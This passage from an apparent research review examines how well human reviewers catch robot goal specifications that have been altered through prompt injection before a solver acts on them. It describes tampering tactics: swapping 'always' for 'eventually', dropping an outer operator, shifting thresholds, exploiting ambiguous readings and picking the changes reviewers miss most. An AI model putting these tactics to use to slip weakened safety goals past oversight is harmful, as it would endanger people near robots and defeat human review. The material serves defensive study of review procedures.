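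*FOL-Proof* (November 2026) removes the language model from the second translation. It uses grammar rules to derive the possible readings of an English sentence, and a program checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to at least one of them. If so, the program certifies the formula. Otherwise it reports that it found no matching reading, that the check was inconclusive, or that the formula was invalid. Planted text in the model's context can't influence the grammar rules. The system works with first-order logic and only with sentences its grammar covers, so a temporal version would need rules for words such as "until" and "whenever".

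An attacker can still get a tampered goal past certification when a sentence has several readings. If the request is "The gate is closed during the shift", a tampered goal with F instead of G would match one of the derived readings and pass. The system has to ask the user which reading they meant.

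## How well people notice a wrong specification

Automatic checks still leave some decisions to a person. Researchers have tested how well people understand temporal logic, mostly by asking them to work out what a specification permits or to translate between formulas and English. A reviewer of a back-translation instead compares an English sentence with a request, so these experiments give only indirect evidence of how many tampered goals a reviewer would catch.

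### Judging what a specification allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, had 62 people check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each participant saw a map and a set of STL constraints on the blue team's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
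- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that meets it loses.

Each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60, half of them valid, and earned a little money for every correct answer. Most were volunteers from the general public. The researchers also invited experts, and 13 of the 62 participants counted as familiar with formal methods.

Participants saw the constraints as a formula, a decision tree or English text. The English text replaced every symbol with words, put each basic statement on its own line and indented the nested parts, much as a rule-based renderer might. Participants preferred it to the other formats, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Average accuracy across all formats was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while guessing would give 33%. Unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle, since the English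 text had none.

Participants also leaned towards answering "valid". Siu and colleagues measured this with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People were right more often than wrong on valid specifications (d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a loss (d = −1.12). The scoring may explain part of the second result. Someone guessing among three options would be wrong two thirds of the time, and someone who recognised a bad specification but chose the wrong reason also scored nothing. Guessing can't explain the first result, though, because it would have made people mostly wrong on valid specifications too.

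Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit would help an attacker who weakens a goal, because a weaker goal still allows everything the original did. In the cold-room example, the tampered rule applies only while the robot is carrying a crate. A reviewer can easily picture the robot delivering the crate and staying out of the occupied room, which the tampered goal allows. To find the problem, they have to picture the robot entering that room without a crate, which nobody asked it to do.

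Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09). Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A warehouse that asked its reviewers to forward only the goals they felt unsure about would therefore miss many of the reviewers' mistakes.

The game is harder than reviewing a back-translation in that participants had to consider every route the constraints allowed on a particular map and check whether any of them lost. A reviewer who asked for ten minutes and reads "from 0 to 2 seconds later" only has to notice the wrong number. A change in the logic requires reasoning more like the game's. Someone who reads "At one moment or more, the alarm is silent or the robot is stopped" has to work out that one silent moment is enough to satisfy the rule. So 45% is probably too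 pessimistic for altered numbers and names, but it may be realistic for altered operators and brackets.

Older experiments that Siu and colleagues review help explain why English text made so little difference. Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. When a specification referred to real things, participants tended to reason about them as they would in everyday life. They also tended to treat a case as relevant because its words matched the rule's. Both habits could affect how people read back-translations, which replace symbols with crates, people and rooms that the reader already has expectations about. For example, a reader who matches words would miss a moved bracket.

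In another study of Z, students on a specification course were correct 89% of the time when recognising symbols, 79% when interpreting implications and 63% on incomplete operations. This fits the idea that people find it harder to reason about what a specification leaves out, although the students were reading notation and had recent training in it.

### Making people work through examples

The same research group then tried to make participants think harder. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group answered without drawing anything. The other two groups first had to draw routes for the robot, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software also checked that each route obeyed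 the specification.

Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group that only answered got 62% right, and the groups that drew routes got 66% and 67%, but the difference was not significant. Drawing increased the time people needed from about 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

In the group without software checks, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. But drawing routes that obeyed the specification didn't guarantee a correct answer. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed it. A specification can allow three winning routes and also allow losing ones, and Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing the three may have narrowed participants' attention to those few.

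One participant imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, and only after ruling that out considered whether it could reach the flag. This is a good way to review a safety rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them. A program could use STL's robustness score to pick out behaviours that only just satisfy the formula. If an attacker had changed the stopping distance from 1.5 metres to 0.15, the program might show the robot driving past someone 16 centimetres away, and a reviewer could see that this was wrong without knowing any formal logic.

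Accuracy in this experiment did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to answer "valid" did not clearly reappear. However, the study was fairly small and could have missed a moderate tendency. Siu and colleagues had also found signs of this tendency when they reanalysed another group's data on whether particular traces satisfied LTL formulas. The tendency is plausible and would be dangerous, but its size is uncertain.

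### What people read into "always" and "until"

That other data came from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed it.

The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions, which the study team used to identify common mistakes. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers with experience of LTL, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. When putting a formula into English, these groups were wrong 23%, 15% and 24% of the time, respectively. When writing a formula for an English sentence, they were wrong 47%, 28% and 47% of the time.

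The difference suggests that people can grasp what a formula means more easily than they can write one, which is encouraging for back-translation. But it doesn't measure how well they review. The participants put short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive into English, which is the back-translator's job, not the reviewer's. Greenman and colleagues also point out that someone can turn `Red U Green` into "Red is on until Green is on" without understanding either version, so they added questions about traces.

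Several of the misconceptions they found concern words that a back-translation would contain:

- **Weak until.** People think that `p U q` holds even if q never happens. About half of the students in the second round made this mistake, as did most of those in the fourth.
- **Exclusive until.** People think that p must stop when q begins. In "the robot holds the crate until someone signs", they would assume that the robot then lets go, although `holding U signed` doesn't require it.
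- **Implicit always.** People add or drop a G. Given a formula that means "if the red light is on now, it is on three steps later", some participants described it as a rule for every moment.
- **Implicit eventually.** People add or drop an F, for example by writing `x` when they mean that x happens at some point.

When participants described formulas, they more often added an "always" or "eventually" that wasn't there than left out one that was. An attacker could exploit this by deleting the outer G ("always") from a rule. The back-translation "If a person is near, the robot stops within two seconds" would still be accurate, but the rule would cover only the first moment of the job, and most readers would assume it always applies. A renderer can avoid this by stating that the rule applies only at that moment.

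#### Finite traces and a tutor

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) later tested people on LTL and on a version of it for traces that end. The table gives the share of wrong answers. Groups had different sets of questions, so comparing across a row is more informative than comparing down a column.

| Group | Deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
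|---|---|---|---|
| 22 computer science students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 computer science students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 respondents recruited through a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 respondents from the same class, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Every group did best with individual traces, which supports showing reviewers a separating trace. The reviewers' task would be even easier than the participants', because they would compare the trace with what they want, not with a formula. The symposium results also show that expertise doesn't remove the problem, although the attendees had only 15 minutes and some probably rushed.

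To say that a red light is on exactly once, 14 people in the new study wrote a formula that means "at some point the red light is on and never comes on again". This rules out later occurrences but allows any number of earlier ones. The tampered cold-room goal `F(delivered ∧ G(occupied → ¬in_cold_room))` has the same gap, because its safety rule starts only at delivery. Someone who overlooks this gap in their own formula may well overlook it in a plain-language translation.

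In another question, some respondents described a formula correctly but drew a wrong conclusion from it. The formula, `G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))`, means that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. These respondents added that the trace must have at least three states, but no finite trace with a red light can satisfy the formula, since every red light requires another one two steps later. A solver given this goal could succeed only by never turning the light on.

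The researchers used their catalogue of mistakes to build a free online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23.4% of 2,261 answers from about 254 users were wrong. In one type of question, the user reads an English sentence and picks the matching formula from a list. Each wrong option differs from the right one by a typical misconception, so the task is similar to spotting an injected change, except that the user has to read formulas. The most common errors, 28.7% of the total, involved an "always" that wasn't there.

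The 23.4% is higher than a general error rate would be, because the tutor gives users more questions on the topics they get wrong. A program also writes the English from fixed patterns, so some of it is hard to follow. It renders `F(n → G z)` as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", and the wording alone could cause a wrong answer. Prasad and colleagues chose not to use language models for the English because a wrong translation would mislead learners. They don't report whether practice with the tutor reduces mistakes, so it's too early to recommend it as training for reviewers.

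Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, offers an explanation for such errors by reanalysing data from a recent study of LTL mistakes using pragmatics, the study of what words convey without stating it. In ordinary speech, "wait here until I call" suggests both that a call will come and that the waiting then ends. If inferences like these cause the mistakes, they should also affect people who read only back-translations and never see a formula. Precise wording would then matter more than lessons in notation.

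### Explanations written by language models

The experiments described so far used formulas or text generated by fixed rules. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, studied explanations written by a language model. Students in a class learned LTL and then interpreted a series of formulas, some with the model's descriptions and some without. The researchers used what they learned to improve their prompt and evaluated the new explanations. The same group's follow-up, *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL* (Kung, Punuru and colleagues, 2026), examines how students use a model's explanations while translating formulas into English.

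These studies come closer to back-translation because a model supplies the English, but their participants were trying to understand a given formula. A reviewer starts with a request and has to decide whether the formula fits it. A description that helps someone understand a formula can still be useless to a reviewer, for example if it makes a tampered goal sound reasonable. Ye and Yin's participants did the reviewer's task in 280 sessions, accepting or correcting back-translations, but nobody reported whether the goals they accepted were correct.

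### When one goal in 200 is tampered with

Half of the specifications in Siu and colleagues' game were invalid. In a warehouse, tampering would be far rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose an attacker has altered one goal in 200, and a reviewer catches 60% of the altered goals and wrongly rejects 5% of the others. These figures are only for illustration. If p is the share of tampered goals, h the share of them that the reviewer catches and f the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is:

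ph / (ph + (1 − p)f) = (0.005 × 0.6) / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 0.057

About 6% of alarms (one in 18) are real, and 40% of attacks pass undetected. A warehouse with 1,000 requests a day would process 100,000 goals in 100 days, 500 of them tampered with. The table shows what happens to these goals under different assumptions.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | Attacks accepted | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
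|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 60%, with 5% false alarms | 300 | 200 | 4,975 | 5.7% |
| Tired reviewer catches 40%, with 2% false alarms | 200 | 300 | 1,990 | 9.1% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject | 420 | 80 | 9,701 | 4.1% |
| Software selects goals for the first reviewer to check | 270 | 230 | 995 | 21.3% |
| Reviewer is right 65% of the time on both kinds of goal | 325 | 175 | 34,825 | 0.9% |

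The tired reviewer has become more willing to accept all specifications, including altered ones. False alarms fall faster than catches, so a larger share of the remaining alarms is justified. A manager who tracked only that share would think the reviews had improved, even though the number of accepted attacks had risen by half.

The fourth row assumes that software flags 90% of tampered goals and 20% of the others, and that the reviewer sees only the flagged ones. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) offers some support for this division of labour. It found that language models could pick out most of the likely faulty specifications for people to check, but were unreliable as final judges. The reviewer in this row has only about 20,000 goals to read, and one in five of the reviewer's alarms is a real attack. However,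 50 attacks never reach the reviewer, so slightly more get through overall, and a skilled attacker would aim for the kinds of changes the software misses.

The last row uses the average accuracy from Hurley and colleagues' experiment and assumes that it applies equally to good and bad goals. At that accuracy, the reviewer would reject more than a third of honest requests, and no warehouse could work that way. For people to review goals routinely, the task has to be much easier than the one in that experiment.

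All five rows count every untampered goal as correct, although translators also make honest mistakes. If such mistakes make a further 5% of goals wrong and the first reviewer also catches 60% of these, about 41% of alarms would be for goals that are wrong, but fewer than 4% would be for attacks. This may help keep the reviewer alert, since rejecting a goal is often the right decision.

#### Repeated attacks and tired reviewers

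An attacker can also try more than once, because a planted document may affect every request that retrieves it. If each tampered goal has a 40% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of k goals is accepted is 1 − 0.6^k, which is 64% for two goals and 92% for five. If the first rejection led someone to find and remove the document, the attacker's chance would stay at 40%, because the first goal would have to succeed. But with 17 false alarms for every real one, staff are unlikely to investigate each rejection that thoroughly.

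The formula holds only if the decisions are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, a reviewer who misunderstands "until" will accept the same change each time.

There is little direct evidence on fatigue. In Hurley and colleagues' experiment, a question's position in the series did not significantly affect accuracy, but there were only ten questions. Eight of the 51 people in the three groups gave up on the task, even though they received $2 for each correct answer, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. In a warehouse, the goals that bored reviewers approve would still count, so the catch rate could be lower than an experiment with motivated volunteers suggests.

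Siu and colleagues note that real users would have some idea of how often a specification is valid, and that nobody knows how this would interact with the lean towards "valid". It seems likely to strengthen that lean, since someone who has approved 199 correct goals in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. To counter this, the warehouse could add its own faulty goals to the queue and block them from reaching the solver. Reviewers would then see wrong goals more often, and the warehouse could measure how many each reviewer catches.

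### An experiment with injected changes

No published experiment appears to have shown people back-translations of deliberately altered goals and measured how many they accepted. Researchers could run such a study without a working prompt injection by altering the formulas themselves, because the study would need to measure only whether reviewers notice the change, regardless of how it was made.

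The participants should be people who might do the job, such as warehouse supervisors with no training in logic. Each would read a request and a back-translation, then accept or reject the goal. Ideally they would write some of the requests themselves, because real users know what they meant, including details they left out. In the capture-the-flag experiments, the researchers supplied the aim.

Prasad and colleagues' tutor has rules for making plausible wrong formulas by replacing G with F, removing an operator, moving a bracket or dropping one side of an "and". The study would also need altered time windows, thresholds, units and object names, which the tutor doesn't cover. Ye and Yin's contrastive pairs could supply more cases. An expert or a solver would have to confirm that each altered goal differs in meaning from the original.

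The researchers could then compare several ways of presenting the same goals:

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Request beside the back-translation, or hidden | Whether people notice omissions when they have to rely on memory |
| Fixed-rule text, or a fluent version of it | Whether readable text hides small changes |
| Text alone, or text with a separating trace | Whether a concrete case exposes changes in logic |
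| One sentence to accept or reject, or two to choose between | Whether a choice removes the lean towards acceptance |

Siu and colleagues proposed asking reviewers to choose between specifications, because a person who has to pick one can't say yes to everything. Reviewers would also need a "neither" option, in case the attacker had deleted a rule and both sentences left it out.

The main results should be the share of tampered goals that people accept, for each type of change, and the share of correct goals that they reject. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if one goal in 20 were tampered with, someone who accepted everything would score 95%.

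The study needs many reviews if attacks are rare. To estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly 370 judgements of tampered goals. If one goal in 200 is tampered with, they need about 74,000 reviews to get that many. If one in 20 is, they need about 7,400, or 74 people reviewing 100 goals each, and somewhat more because judgements by the same person resemble each other. Researchers could compare this group with a second one, in which half of the goals are tampered with, to see how much rarity lowers the catch rate. They could then use the difference to cautiously estimate the catch rate when tampering is closer to one goal in 200.

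Testing reviewers on random changes would still overestimate how many attacks they would catch, because an attacker can choose changes that are hard to notice. The researchers should therefore take the changes that the first participants missed most often and test them on new people. If reviewers caught 60% of random changes but 20% of the selected ones, the researchers should plan for the 20% rate.
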